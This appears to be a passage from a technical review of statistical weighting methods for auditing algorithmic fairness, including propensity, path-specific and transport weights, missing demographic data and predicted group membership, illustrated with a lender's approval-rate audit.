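Weighting beat stratification in the first two settings and lost in the third, probably because the groups were far apart. At the settings used, the best possible classifier would identify group membership correctly about 93% of the time, and few members of either group resembled the other. Ogura and Takeda attribute the loss to a wrong propensity model, but that is less likely because they drew both groups' covariates from normal distributions with the same spread, and logistic regression has exactly the right form for such data.

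They also suggest checking a propensity model by its AUC, the chance that a random member of the group gets a higher score than a random non-member. A very low AUC may mean the model has missed something, or only that the groups are similar. A very high AUC should worry an auditor because it means hardly any members are comparable to non-members.

Weights from the correct model can perform worse than weights from a simpler one. In one of Linden's simulations, the group labels came from a probit model (a close relative of logistic regression) that allowed for unequal variability. Fitting that model gave more biased and more variable estimates than fitting a plain logistic regression. With 5,000 records, the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision) in the least stable part of the analysis was about 19% of the actual number under the true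 model and about 30% under logistic regression. The true model's disadvantage faded as the variability became more even. Linden recommends checking the weights as well as the model's fit, but not deliberately fitting a wrong model.

Logistic regression on a few covariates is a sensible start for the lender. If the weighted income distribution of group b still differs from everyone's, the lender can add a squared term or try a more flexible model. The model predicts race only so that the weights can make these distributions match.

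### From a standardised rate to a causal one

Many papers that use these weights interpret the result causally. They write Y(a) for a potential outcome, the outcome a person would have as a member of group a, and estimate P(Y(a)=1), the outcome probability if everyone belonged to group a. We observe Y(a) only for people in group a.

Three assumptions turn one quantity into the other. Consistency means that for actual members of group a, the observed outcome Y is Y(a). No unmeasured confounding means that among people with the same X, group membership is unrelated to the potential outcomes. The third is overlap, which the weights need in any case. Then

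P(Y(a)=1) = E[ P(Y(a)=1 | X) ]

= E[ P(Y(a)=1 | A=a, X) ], by no unmeasured confounding,

= E[ P(Y=1 | A=a, X) ], by consistency.

The last line is the standardised outcome probability. Overlap ensures that the conditional probabilities in it are defined. An auditor can check overlap at least roughly in the data, but no amount of data on A, X and Y can establish the absence of unmeasured confounding.

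In *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019) add the condition that one person's outcome doesn't depend on anyone else's group. They consider this plausible for the decisions they study, but it would fail for a lender with a fixed budget, where approving one more applicant means rejecting another.

Confounding also has an unusual meaning here. In a drug trial without randomisation, a confounder is something like age, which affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. Hardly any of the features on a loan application could have affected the applicant's sex, but sex may have influenced later features such as income, debt and occupation. Khademi and colleagues concede in a footnote that adjusting for such features probably isolates a direct effect of the protected attribute and leaves out any effect that runs through the features.

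So in the lender's calculation, "if everyone belonged to group b" would mean only that everyone's race changed while their incomes and debts stayed the same. For that reading, the lender also needs to have measured whatever affects both income and approval, such as health or family wealth.

### Is race or sex the kind of thing that can be a cause?

The oldest objection is that nobody can assign people a race or a sex. The statistician Paul Holland (1986) summarized it as "no causation without manipulation". On this view, a drug can have a causal effect because we can describe what giving or withholding it would involve, but an attribute like race cannot. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of a woman who was turned down for a job. To observe what would have happened to her as a man, we would have to go back in time and change her sex.

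One reply, from Greiner and Rubin (2011), is to study the effect of *perceived* race or sex, which an experimenter can change without changing the person. Researchers do this when they send employers identical CVs under different names, or send matched pairs of testers to rent the same flat. It is even easier with a computer model, because if race is one of its inputs, the lender can change that field and run the model again. This approach works well for the final decision, but it leaves out the earlier effects of race, such as its effect on the applicant's income.

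VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) asked how much of a gap between racial groups would remain if the groups had the same distribution of, say, income. This hypothetical changes incomes rather than anyone's race, and we can at least imagine policies that would equalise incomes.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that sex is a social category partly made up of the features that causal models treat as its effects. If belonging to a racial group consists partly in living in certain places and being treated in certain ways, it isn't clear what we would be changing if we changed someone's race and kept the rest. This objection goes further than Holland's because it also applies to imaginary interventions.

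Linden avoids the dispute in an analysis of a gap in smoking between heterosexual women and women who identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual. Linden notes that sexual-minority status is "not an assignable treatment", and so treats the results as a breakdown of an adjusted disparity, not as the effect of a possible intervention.

The descriptive reading suits the lender's audit better because it avoids the causal assumptions and changes only the wording of the finding. The lender can report the approval rate for members of group b, weighted to match the incomes and debts of all applicants, but not that all applicants would have had that rate as members of group b. If it wants to prove that a loan officer reacted to race, an experiment with altered applications would be much stronger evidence than any weighted comparison.

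### Early uses in fairness research

Khademi and colleagues were among the first to apply the weights to algorithmic fairness. They call a decision rule "fair on average causal effect" (FACE) if the average of Y(a) equals the average of Y(b) over the whole population. To test for it, they use stabilised weights, which have the group's overall share on top instead of 1:

P(A=a) / π_a(x).

By Bayes' rule, this is the density of x in the whole population divided by its density among members of group a. It is therefore an importance weight like the pollster's, with group a as the sample and the whole population as the target. *Accurate and Fair Machine Learning based on Causality* (Chikahara, 2022) describes inverse-propensity weighting in general as this kind of importance sampling. The extra factor cancels in a normalised average for one group because it appears in both the numerator and the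 denominator.

Instead of taking a weighted average, Khademi and colleagues fit a weighted regression of the outcome on the protected attribute and the covariates, and use the protected attribute's coefficient as their estimate. For a yes-or-no outcome, this coefficient is a log odds ratio. In the Adult data, a standard set of US census records, they found that the odds of earning more than $50,000 were 0.34 times as high for women as for men. An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of rates. If 30% of men earned that much, an odds ratio of 0.34 would imply that about 13% of women did, not the 10% implied by a ratio of rates. An auditor who wants standardised probabilities should calculate the weighted averages directly.

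The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio from about 0.17 to 0.70, which is very wide for 46,033 people. When Khademi and colleagues instead matched women to men with similar propensities, the standard errors were about a third as large, although the matched analysis estimates a slightly different quantity because it averages over women only. The weighted estimate is probably imprecise because the covariates predicted sex too well. Before matching, the average propensity scores of men and women were more than three standard deviations apart.

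In their second application, Khademi and colleagues studied arrests after police stops in New York in 2014. In the weighted analysis, the estimated odds of arrest for Black-Hispanic men were 1.31 times those for white men (p = 0.03), but the difference was not significant in any of the four matched analyses. They suggest that the results differ because weighting averages over everybody and matching averages over the minority group. Chance is an equally good explanation, since the matched log odds ratios ranged from 0.05 to 0.32, the weighted one was 0.27, and every standard error was above 0.12.

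They also tested the method on simulated data without discrimination, and it correctly found none. But the regression would have found a coefficient of zero with any weights, because the simulated outcome was an exact linear combination of the covariates, with no randomness, and the regression included all of them.

Ogura and Takeda used the weights to train a model as well as to test one. Their method, FairCEE, minimises prediction error under the constraint that the inverse-propensity estimate of the gap between the groups is exactly zero. They use the normalised form, and the propensity depends only on "explanatory" features, which the user considers legitimate reasons for a difference. If every input to the model counted as explanatory, the constraint would have almost no effect, because the gap would already be zero.

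The trained model takes no protected attribute as an input, so the lender could train it on the 4,000 labelled records and run it on the other 50,000 applicants. For yes-or-no outcomes, the groups' average probabilities can still differ when the constraint is met, because it applies to the model's linear scores before a curve converts them to probabilities. Suppose half of one group scores 4 and half scores −2, while everyone in the other group scores 1. Both groups average 1, but their average probabilities are 55% and 73%.

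The weighted version had mixed results against stratification on three real datasets. Its prediction error and raw gap were smaller on the Adult data but larger on another dataset. Ogura and Takeda ran each comparison only once. Their second version of FairCEE, which adds models of the outcome, estimated discrimination most accurately in all three simulations.

### Weights for some pathways and not others

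The methods so far either treat a covariate as a legitimate reason for a gap or leave it out of the adjustment. In *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021) wanted to distinguish the routes by which a protected attribute affects a decision.

The example is hiring for physically demanding work. A is 1 for men and 0 for women, Q is the applicant's qualifications, D is the number of children, and M is physical strength. Sex affects both D and M. Rejecting a woman because the job needs more strength than she has may be fair, but rejecting her because she is a woman or because of her children is unfair. The employer could drop A and D from the model, but this would make it less accurate if D also carried useful information unrelated to sex.

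Chikahara and colleagues compare two hypothetical hiring rates. In the first, everyone is a woman and has the number of children and the strength they would have as a woman. In the second, everyone is a man and has the number of children they would have as a man, but the strength they would have as a woman. Strength is the same in both, so any difference between the rates must come through the unfair routes.

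They estimate each rate with a weighted average of c(x), the classifier's probability of hiring someone with features x. The first average uses only the women in the training data, with the familiar weight

w = 1 / P̂(A=0 | q).

The second uses only the men, with the weight

w′ = [ P̂(A=1 | q, d) · P̂(A=0 | q, d, m) ] / [ P̂(A=1 | q) · P̂(A=0 | q, d) · P̂(A=1 | q, d, m) ].

This expression has two parts. The first is the ordinary inverse-propensity weight for men, 1 / P̂(A=1 | q). By Bayes' rule, the second equals the probability of strength m among women divided by its probability among men, given the same qualifications and number of children. This ratio is also an importance weight, and weighting by it gives the men in the sample the strength distribution of women.

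Suppose that for one man in the data P̂(A=1 | q) = 0.5, P̂(A=1 | q, d) = 0.2 and P̂(A=1 | q, d, m) = 0.05. His qualifications say nothing about his sex, while his number of children and his strength are both more typical of women. His weight is

w′ = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.19 / 0.02 = 9.5.

A weight based on qualifications alone would be 1 / 0.5 = 2. The full weight is 4.75 times as large because his strength is 4.75 times as common among comparable women as among comparable men. Errors in the propensities also matter more. If the last propensity were 0.025 instead of 0.05, the weight would be 19.5 instead of 9.5.

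Chikahara and colleagues fit the propensity models to the training data first, then hold the weights fixed while they train the classifier. Otherwise, training could reduce measured unfairness by distorting the propensities. They weight the same records they used to fit the models, so a flexible propensity model could memorise those records.

The weights estimate the same quantity as the hypothetical only if the causal diagram is right, every combination of features occurs for both sexes, and no unobserved factor affects two or more of the variables. The routes must also be separable. For example, if having children affected strength, the effect of sex on D would be part of both a fair route and an unfair one, and the data would not be enough to separate them.

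### From the weighted averages to a penalty

Equal hiring rates would not satisfy Chikahara and colleagues, because the unfair routes could help some people and harm an equal number of others. They want the two hypothetical decisions to agree for each person. Nobody can observe both decisions for the same person, so they use an upper limit. If p̂₀ and p̂₁ are the two weighted averages, the penalty is

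G = p̂₁(1 − p̂₀) + (1 − p̂₁)p̂₀.

This is the chance that two independent coin flips, with those probabilities of heads, come out differently. They prove that the share of people for whom the two decisions disagree is at most twice this number, however the decisions are related. Training then minimises the prediction error plus a multiple of G.

The guarantee holds but is restrictive, because G is close to zero only if both rates are close to 0 or both are close to 1. Suppose an employer hires a quarter of applicants based solely on qualifications, so that the two decisions agree for everyone. Both rates are 25%, G is 0.375, and the upper limit is 75%, although the true figure is zero. The penalty therefore pushes the classifier towards giving everyone the same answer. Chikahara and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may be too strict, but argue that in practice it reduces accuracy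 only slightly.

Their averages also divide by the number of records instead of the sum of the weights. If the classifier hires everyone, p̂₀ and p̂₁ are the average weights, which might be 1.0 and 1.2. G is then −0.2, lower than it could be for any real pair of probabilities, so the training would reward an error in the weights. Dividing by the sum of the weights would prevent this.

### The experiments

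Chikahara and colleagues tested the method on simulated hiring data (5,000 training and 1,000 test records) and on two real datasets. In the German credit data (900 training and 100 test records), they predicted whether an applicant was a good risk and counted effects of sex through savings and other finances as unfair. In the Adult data (34,001 training and 10,870 test records), they predicted whether income was above $50,000 and counted effects of sex through marital status as unfair.

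They compared the penalty with removing the inputs on the unfair routes and with an earlier method by Nabi and Shpitser (2018), which limits only the average difference. The logistic regression classifiers had the following test accuracies.

| Method | Simulated | German credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 87.8% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Limit on the average difference | 83.4% | 77.5% | 79.0% |
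| Penalty of Chikahara and colleagues | 78.2% | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Inputs on unfair routes removed | 76.1% | 73.8% | 74.4% |

The penalty brought every measure of unfairness close to zero. Limiting the average difference brought that difference close to zero but not the measures of unfairness to individuals. On the simulated data, where Chikahara and colleagues knew the equations, they could generate both hypothetical decisions for each person and count how often the two disagreed. This is the best evidence for the method, since the count doesn't depend on the weights. On the real data, they could only estimate unfairness with the same kind of weights they had used in training.

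The Adult result is less impressive than it looks. About 75% of people with complete records in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a classifier that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time, but it would be useless even if it were fair. When Chikahara and colleagues replaced logistic regression with a neural network, the accuracy with the penalty was again 75.2%, while the unconstrained accuracy rose to 83.2%. We would expect this if the penalty had led both classifiers to give nearly everyone the same prediction, though the accuracies alone can't prove that it did.

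The simulated data have a different weakness, which is that they violate overlap. Strength equals 3A plus a random term multiplied by Q, so when Q is zero, every man has a strength of 3 and every woman a strength of 0. With the limits that Chikahara and colleagues place on the random term, strength reveals an applicant's sex for every value of Q from −2 to 2, a range that covers more than a third of applicants. Among these applicants, no man has a woman's strength, so there are no such men for the path-specific weights to reweight.

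### What the lender could use

The classifier in these experiments takes A as an input. The lender could train such a classifier on its 4,000 labelled records but couldn't run it on this year's 50,000 applicants, whose race it doesn't know. The lender can still use the estimator by running its existing credit model, which doesn't use race, on the 4,000 research applicants and putting the model's decisions in place of c(x).

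If address takes the place of children and income takes the place of strength, the lender could use the weights to estimate how much the model's use of address contributes to the gap, without adjusting for differences due to income. This is more informative than adjusting for every input, but the lender has to assume a causal diagram, and it is not obvious whether address affects income or income affects address.

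Similar weights are still in use. Linden's smoking study covers 40,293 women, of whom 4,130 identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual. It estimates how much of the gap in smoking would remain if both groups had been equally likely to start before age 15. One set of its weights contains the same ratio of propensities as w′. In both papers, the ratio comes from the economist Martin Huber (2014). Linden also calculates the ratio directly, by modelling how likely women in each group were to start early.

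The two versions agreed closely until Linden added the survey's own sampling weights. The propensity version then attributed somewhat more of the gap to early smoking, and it matched the target distribution of early smoking less well. In simulations where the intermediate variable was continuous and behaved differently in the two groups, the propensity version removed less than half of the bias because its propensity model was too simple for the data. A larger sample didn't help. If the lender uses path-specific weights, it should calculate them both ways and treat a disagreement as a sign that at least one of its models is wrong.

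## Can labelled training data be reweighted to describe a new population?

With inverse-propensity weights, the lender's estimates apply to the 4,000 research applicants, who applied a few years ago. To estimate the raw approval rates among this year's 50,000 applicants, the lender can give the same records transport weights instead.

Write the weight as w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x), the share of this year's applicants with covariates x divided by the share of research applicants with them. With both sums running over the training records with A = a, the normalised estimate is

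(sum of w(x) · Y) / (sum of w(x)).

Divide the top by the number of training records, and it estimates the following, where Σ adds up over all values of x:

E_train[ w(X) · Y · 1(A=a) ] = Σ p_train(x) · w(x) · P_train(A=a, Y=1 | x)

= Σ p_deploy(x) · P_train(A=a, Y=1 | x).

Suppose that people with the same x have the same mix of groups and outcomes in both populations. Then P_train in the last line equals P_deploy, and the sum is P_deploy(A=a, Y=1). The same steps without Y turn the denominator into P_deploy(A=a). The ratio is therefore P_deploy(Y=1 | A=a), the rate the lender wants. Statisticians call this covariate shift, because only the distribution of the covariates changes. The training data must also include every x found in deployment.

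In the two-neighbourhood example, half of the 200 labelled applicants come from each neighbourhood. If 25% of this year's applicants come from the high-income neighbourhood and 75% from the low-income one, the weights are 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 for labelled applicants from the high-income neighbourhood and 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 for those from the low-income one.

| Neighbourhood | Weight | Group a, weighted approvals | Group b, weighted approvals |
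|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.5 | 24.5 of 35 | 12 of 15 |
| Low income | 1.5 | 9 of 45 | 31.5 of 105 |
| Both | | 33.5 of 80 (41.9%) | 43.5 of 120 (36.3%) |

Both rates fall, and the gap narrows from 10 points to 5.6. Group a now benefits less from location, with 44% of its weighted members living in the high-income neighbourhood compared with 12.5% of group b's.

Dividing by the sum of the weights is essential. Each group has 100 labelled members, and dividing by 100 would reverse the gap, giving 33.5% for group a and 43.5% for group b. The error arises because group a's share of applicants has fallen from 50% to 40%.

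### Getting the ratio from a classifier

The lender can calculate the weights by counting if there is only one covariate with two values. When the covariates are income, debt and a dozen other features, estimating two densities and dividing one by the other is hard, and it is easier to train a classifier to tell the two sets of records apart.

The lender stacks its 4,000 training records on its 50,000 deployment records and fits a model of g(x), the probability that a record with covariates x comes from deployment. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

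g(x) / (1 − g(x)) = [n_deploy · p_deploy(x)] / [n_train · p_train(x)],

where n_deploy and n_train are the numbers of records. Rearranging gives

w(x) = (n_train / n_deploy) · g(x) / (1 − g(x)).

*Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift* (2024) gives this derivation. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) uses the equivalence to fit density ratios with ordinary classification software.

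If the lender's records follow the neighbourhood example, the high-income neighbourhood has 2,000 training records and 12,500 deployment records. The odds are 12,500 / 2,000 = 6.25, and multiplying by 4,000 / 50,000 = 0.08 gives the weight of 0.5. In the low-income neighbourhood, the odds are 37,500 / 2,000 = 18.75, and the weight is 1.5. Without the correction for sample sizes, the weights would be 12.5 times too large. This factor cancels in the normalised estimator, but it matters if the lender caps weights at a fixed value or checks that they average about 1.

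As with propensities, the classifier should not predict for records it was trained on. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) divides both datasets into folds, fits the classifier without the fold it will predict for, and uses the class sizes from that fit in the correction. The lender should also leave out fields such as the application date, which perfectly separates old records from new ones but does not help predict approval.

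The probabilities need to be accurate, especially near 1, where a record with g(x) = 0.99 gets a weight of 7.9 and one with g(x) = 0.995 gets 15.9. Logistic regression is the usual choice. It is the most precise method in large samples if its form is right, but it can do badly otherwise.

Estimating importance weights with a classifier requires individual records from both populations. An outside auditor may have only averages for the new one, such as its mean income. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) addresses this case, where the auditor can neither train the classifier nor compute an outcome model's predictions for the new population.

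### Changes that the weights miss

The stability assumption has two parts, because

P(A=a, Y=1 | x) = π_a(x) · P(Y=1 | A=a, x).

Suppose members of group b have moved into the high-income neighbourhood, so that its applicants are now half group a and half group b. Everything else is as before. The true approval rates this year are then 37.9% for group a and 39.6% for group b, but the transport estimates are still 41.9% and 36.3%, which gives the gap the wrong sign. In the unlabelled records, the only change would be a rise in the neighbourhood's overall approval rate from 73% to 75%.

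The other factor changes if the lender ends its affirmative action policy, or if a recession makes borrowers at every income less likely to repay. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies a harder version in which the outcome rate changes by different amounts in different groups. When the outcome is a model's decision and the model uses only X, the lender can avoid this problem by running this year's model on the old records. Then only the mix of groups at each x has to stay the same.

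When Y is a loan officer's decision, the lender knows this year's values, so it can instead add Y to the classifier's inputs and use the weight p_deploy(x, y) / p_train(x, y). The method then requires P(A=a | x, y) to be the same in both populations. Approvals can become rarer as long as the approved and rejected applicants at each x have the same racial mix as before. The method still fails if the affirmative action policy ends, because that changes who gets approved within a neighbourhood.

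A covariate's meaning can also change between populations. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh et al., 2021) gives the example of a flu diagnosis model used at several sites. Some sites measure patients' temperatures and others ask patients to report them, so the same reading is better evidence at some sites than at others. The paper's method uses a causal graph of what differs between the sites to keep only features that make the outcome independent of the site, which here excludes temperature. The lender has the same problem if applicants stated their own incomes in the research project but it now checks payslips. Dropping income might not help, because approval depends on it and incomes may have changed too.

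Singh and colleagues prove that fairness in a new population can't be determined in general without assumptions like these. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, reach a similar conclusion by treating the training data as a selected part of the target population. If selection depends only on X, transport weights can correct for it. If it depends on A, outcome rates among people with the same A and X are the same in the target population, but the mix of groups at each value of X differs. If it depends on Y together with X or A, the outcome rates can differ too.

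Pfohl and colleagues also tested whether race and ethnicity help predict outcomes in US census data once other features are known. Race and ethnicity only slightly improved predictions of income above $50,000, but they improved predictions of public health insurance for nearly every group. Transport weights can account for such differences between groups if the differences are the same in both populations, because the labelled records include both group membership and outcomes.

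### Tests on real populations

Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, ran a test close to the lender's problem. They used census data from one US state, including incomes, and only covariates from another to estimate the share of people in the second state earning more than $50,000. They did this for pairs of states and compared each estimate with the actual share.

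Two standard covariate-shift methods did worse than the new ones that Jin and Rothenhäusler propose. One combined estimated weights with a model of the outcome, and the other chose the least variable weights that matched the target's average covariates. Their errors were especially large when the target was Missouri, North Carolina or Tennessee, and their 95% intervals contained the actual share too rarely. The new methods' intervals contained it more often, but still too rarely for some states, including California and New York. The comparison doesn't include the unweighted rate from the first state, so we can't tell whether weighting made the estimates worse. It also doesn't break the results down by race or sex.

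The intervals fail because they allow only for sampling error, which is tiny in samples this large. Jin and Rothenhäusler add a term δ² for many small, unsystematic differences between populations. (This δ is unrelated to the demographic disparity.) When all the differences are of this kind, the gap between the two samples' averages has variance

(1/n_train + 1/n_deploy + δ²) · Var(Y).

With samples of 4,000 and 50,000 records and an approval rate near 50%, the margin of error is about ±1.6 points if δ² is zero. If δ² is 0.001, the margin is about ±3.5 points, and collecting more records cannot bring it below about ±3.1. The lender can estimate δ² from the covariates alone if outcomes differ between populations in the same haphazard way as the covariates.

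One estimator starts from the average outcome in the first population and moves it only part of the way towards what the covariates predict for the second. If the rate is 40% and a model predicts that the second population's covariates should raise it by 6 points, the estimate might be 44.5% instead of 46%. This avoids correcting for every accidental difference in covariates.

In earlier work in social science, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies that repeated experiments on 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. When they predicted each site's result from another site's, adjusting for covariates such as age, gender and education, the intervals were again too narrow. They also cite a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

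Jin and colleagues found that, on a standard scale, the shift that covariates couldn't explain was often smaller than the shift in the covariates themselves. Measured differences might therefore give a rough limit on unmeasured ones. They caution that this applies to sites trying to run the same study. The limit may not hold for a lender that has started advertising to a different kind of customer. If the lender's research project ran for two years, the lender could at least use the first year's records to predict the second year's group rates and check how far off the predictions are.

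### When only some people state their group

Now suppose the lender asks all this year's applicants for their race and some decline to answer. Let R = 1 for applicants who answer, and let ρ(x, y) be the probability of answering among applicants with covariates x and approval decision y. The lender gives each respondent the weight 1/ρ(x, y) and calculates the weighted approval rate in each group. It can condition on y because it knows its decision for every applicant.

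Correcting for nonresponse is a transport problem, with respondents as the training population and all applicants as the deployment population. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) notes this equivalence. If answering depends only on x, the ratio of the applicant density to the respondent density is P(R=1)/ρ(x), where R=1 marks a response and ρ(x) = P(R=1 | x). The constant P(R=1) cancels in a normalised average.

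*Race and Ethnicity and Prehospital Use of Opioid or Ketamine Analgesia*, a study of emergency medical records in the United States, reports that race was missing for 48.7% of patients in New England but only 4.1% in the region that includes Texas. Weighting by region would count each New England patient with a recorded race as 1.95 patients and each such patient in the Texas region as 1.04.

Whether such weights work depends on why the data are missing. Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, use the standard three categories:

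- Data are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with anyone's characteristics, as when a fault deletes one form in ten.
- They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on recorded information, such as neighbourhood or the lender's decision. The weights are designed for this case.
- They are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing value itself, as when people of one race are less willing to state it than otherwise similar people.

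The last case is a concern in health data. *Comparing Multiple Imputation Methods to Address Missing Patient Demographics* reports that people in underserved groups are more likely to lack a recorded race, so vaccination rates are distorted when analysts exclude people whose race is missing. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* describes a study of coronavirus infections in which accounting for missing race increased most of the estimated differences between minority groups and white people.

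Refusal that depends on race doesn't always bias a group's rate. In the original example, where the true rates are 55% and 45%, suppose everyone in group a answers and a random half of group b does. The respondents' unweighted rates are still 55% and 45%, because the people who answer are typical of their group. Weights based on neighbourhood and decision change them to 53.4% and 43.9%, so the correction introduces an error.

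Refusal is a serious problem when it depends on both race and outcome. Suppose everyone answers except half of the rejected applicants in group b. The unweighted rates are 55% for group a and 62% for group b. Weighting changes these to 48% and 53%, which narrows the gap but still puts group b ahead when it is really 10 points behind. The lender can't detect this error from its own records, because it doesn't know the race of the applicants who refused to answer.

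In *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2024) estimate how likely people in each true group are to report their group correctly, report it wrongly or leave the question blank. They start from a prior guess, for example that about 50% of men answer correctly, 10% answer wrongly and 40% leave it blank. They use this model to train fair classifiers, but an auditor could adapt it by trying several plausible refusal patterns and reporting how much each group's estimated outcome rate changes.

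All of these methods need some records that contain both A and the outcome. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) considers an organisation that has A in one dataset and its model's data in another. It calculates the range of fairness values consistent with both datasets. This range may be wide, but it shows uncertainty that a single number would leave out.

### How much does weighting help?

Zhang and Long measured the benefit of weighting by deliberately deleting data. In their setting, the group is always known and the missing values are other features or the outcome, but the weights have the same form. They estimate the difference in a model's accuracy between two groups, using only complete records and weighting each by the inverse of the probability that it is complete.

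One of the datasets holds the records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict whether a person will be arrested again within two years. The groups are men and women. The table gives the average error in the estimated accuracy gap, in percentage points, over 100 repetitions.

| Weights | Missing completely at random | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
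|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 | 1.52 | 5.32 |
| True probabilities | 1.14 | 1.14 | 3.83 |
| Logistic regression | 1.17 | 1.24 | 5.11 |
| Random forest | 1.16 | 1.46 | 5.32 |
| Boosted trees | 1.19 | 1.37 | 5.05 |
| Support vector machine | 1.37 | 46.5 | 9.64 |

When the data were missing at random, weights estimated by logistic regression removed most of the avoidable error. Logistic regression had an advantage because Zhang and Long had deleted the data according to a logistic formula. Weights estimated by a support vector machine made the error about 30 times as large as it was without weights. When the data were missing not at random, none of the estimated weights helped much.

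Their other dataset covers 649 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, and the weights look worse here. With data missing at random, the average error (in thousandths) was 3.80 without weights, 4.61 with weights from logistic regression and 7.35 with weights from a random forest. Logistic regression again had the correct form, but the data have 1,000 gene-expression features and the training set had only 500 patients. Zhang and Long consider these findings consistent with the first dataset, but the difference matters to an auditor because a correct model fitted to too little data can be no better than using no weights.

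They also prove an upper limit on the error. It grows with the average squared weight and with the mismatch between the weighted data and the target population, and it shrinks as the smaller group gets larger. In a simulation with 50,000 people in each group, the true accuracy gap was about 13 points, but the limit implied only that it was between 0 and 25, a range too wide for most audits.

### The same weights in fair training

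In *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019) use transport weights to train models for a new population. They propose one method for when A is recorded only in the training population, as with the lender, and another for when it is recorded only in the new population.

The first method, prevalence-constrained covariate shift (PCCS), starts from transport weights estimated by logistic regression. It then changes these weights as little as possible so that the weighted outcome rates of any two groups differ by no more than a chosen limit, while keeping each group's share of the total weight the same. Because the groups have similar outcome rates in the reweighted data, a model trained on it tends to give them similar scores.

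The other method, target-fair covariate shift (TFCS), measures the gap in average scores directly in the new population. It repeatedly adjusts the training weights to reduce a combination of prediction error and that gap.

Coston and colleagues tested both on a 2015 survey of US medical spending, training on people with below-median incomes and predicting high medical costs for the rest. They also used data modelled on mobile-phone loans in East Africa, training on one country and predicting repayment in another. In the table, AUC measures how well the model predicts the outcome, and the gap is the largest difference in average score between any two groups, in percentage points. The groups are defined by sex and race in the medical data, and by sex and age in the loan data.

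| Method | Medical: AUC | Medical: gap | Loans: AUC | Loans: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.799 | 18.9 | 0.642 | 2.5 |
| Transport weights only | 0.786 | 12.3 | 0.639 | 2.7 |
| PCCS | 0.788 | 9.7 | 0.630 | 1.5 |
| TFCS | 0.708 | 1.4 | 0.639 | 1.8 |

Both methods reduced the gaps, usually with little loss of accuracy. The exception was TFCS on the medical data, where Coston and colleagues deliberately set the fairness penalty very high. An auditor can't rely on PCCS weights to estimate group rates, because these weights force the estimated gap below the chosen limit whatever the true gap is.

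The medical data also show why old group rates can mislead. White men were 3.0 percentage points more likely than black women to have high costs among people with lower incomes, but 3.4 points less likely among people with higher incomes. Coston and colleagues had the data to check whether transport weights would recover the higher-income difference from the lower-income population, but they used the weights only for training.

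In *Robust Fairness Under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2021) take a more cautious approach. They train the model for the worst case consistent with the statistics of the training data, while requiring the model to be fair in the new population.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested how missing group labels affect which fairness method an audit recommends. Tomar hid race and sex from the training step in four US census tasks, sometimes at random and sometimes mostly for minorities. Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons. Repeating the audit with complete labels and a different random seed, which also changed some of the sampled data, changed the recommendation in 53.8%. Tomar kept the true labels for evaluation, so these results do not measure how missing labels affect estimated group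 rates.

If A is missing from both populations, one idea is to use features that experts consider related to it. In *Fair Classification under Covariate Shift and Missing Protected Attribute*, Manan Singh (2021) combined transport weights with a penalty on the correlation between a model's predictions and such features. The protected attribute was sex. In the Adult census data, where the model had to transfer from younger people to older ones, the related features were family relationship, marital status and working hours. In the medical spending survey, they were pregnancy, honourable discharge from the military and income.

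The combined method did not clearly outperform dropping the related features. On the medical data, dropping them gave an AUC of 0.803 and a 6.0-point gap between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions. Every setting of the combined method that Singh reports had a lower AUC and a larger gap. On the Adult data, dropping the features gave an AUC of 0.783 and a 10.0-point gap. The combined method could reduce the gap to 4.0 points, but its AUC fell to 0.725.

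Strengthening the penalty on the medical data widened the gap from 6.5 points to 21.0. Reducing a model's correlation with pregnancy, military discharge and income evidently doesn't make it treat men and women alike.

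## What happens when records are weighted by predicted group membership?

Suppose the lender wants approval rates by race from this year's 50,000 applications alone. It knows the decision on each application but has to predict each applicant's race. It could treat every prediction as a fact or use the predicted probabilities as membership weights.

Chen and colleagues proposed using the weighted average instead of treating each person's predicted group as their true group. In a large sample with correct probabilities, its only bias comes from the covariance between group membership and the outcome among people with the same proxies. In the two-neighbourhood example, this bias makes the estimated gap 18.4 points when the true gap is 10.

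### When predictions become labels

More commonly, auditors choose a threshold q of at least 0.5, assign a person to group a or b if the probability of that group exceeds q, and drop everyone else.

In the example, a threshold of 0.5 assigns the high-income neighbourhood to group a and the low-income one to group b, which gives an estimated gap of 46 points. The error arises in two steps.

| | Group a | Group b | Gap |
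|---|---|---|---|
| True approval rates | 55% | 45% | +10 |
| Leave out members living in the "wrong" neighbourhood | 70% | 30% | +40 |
| Add their neighbours from the other group | 73% | 27% | +46 |

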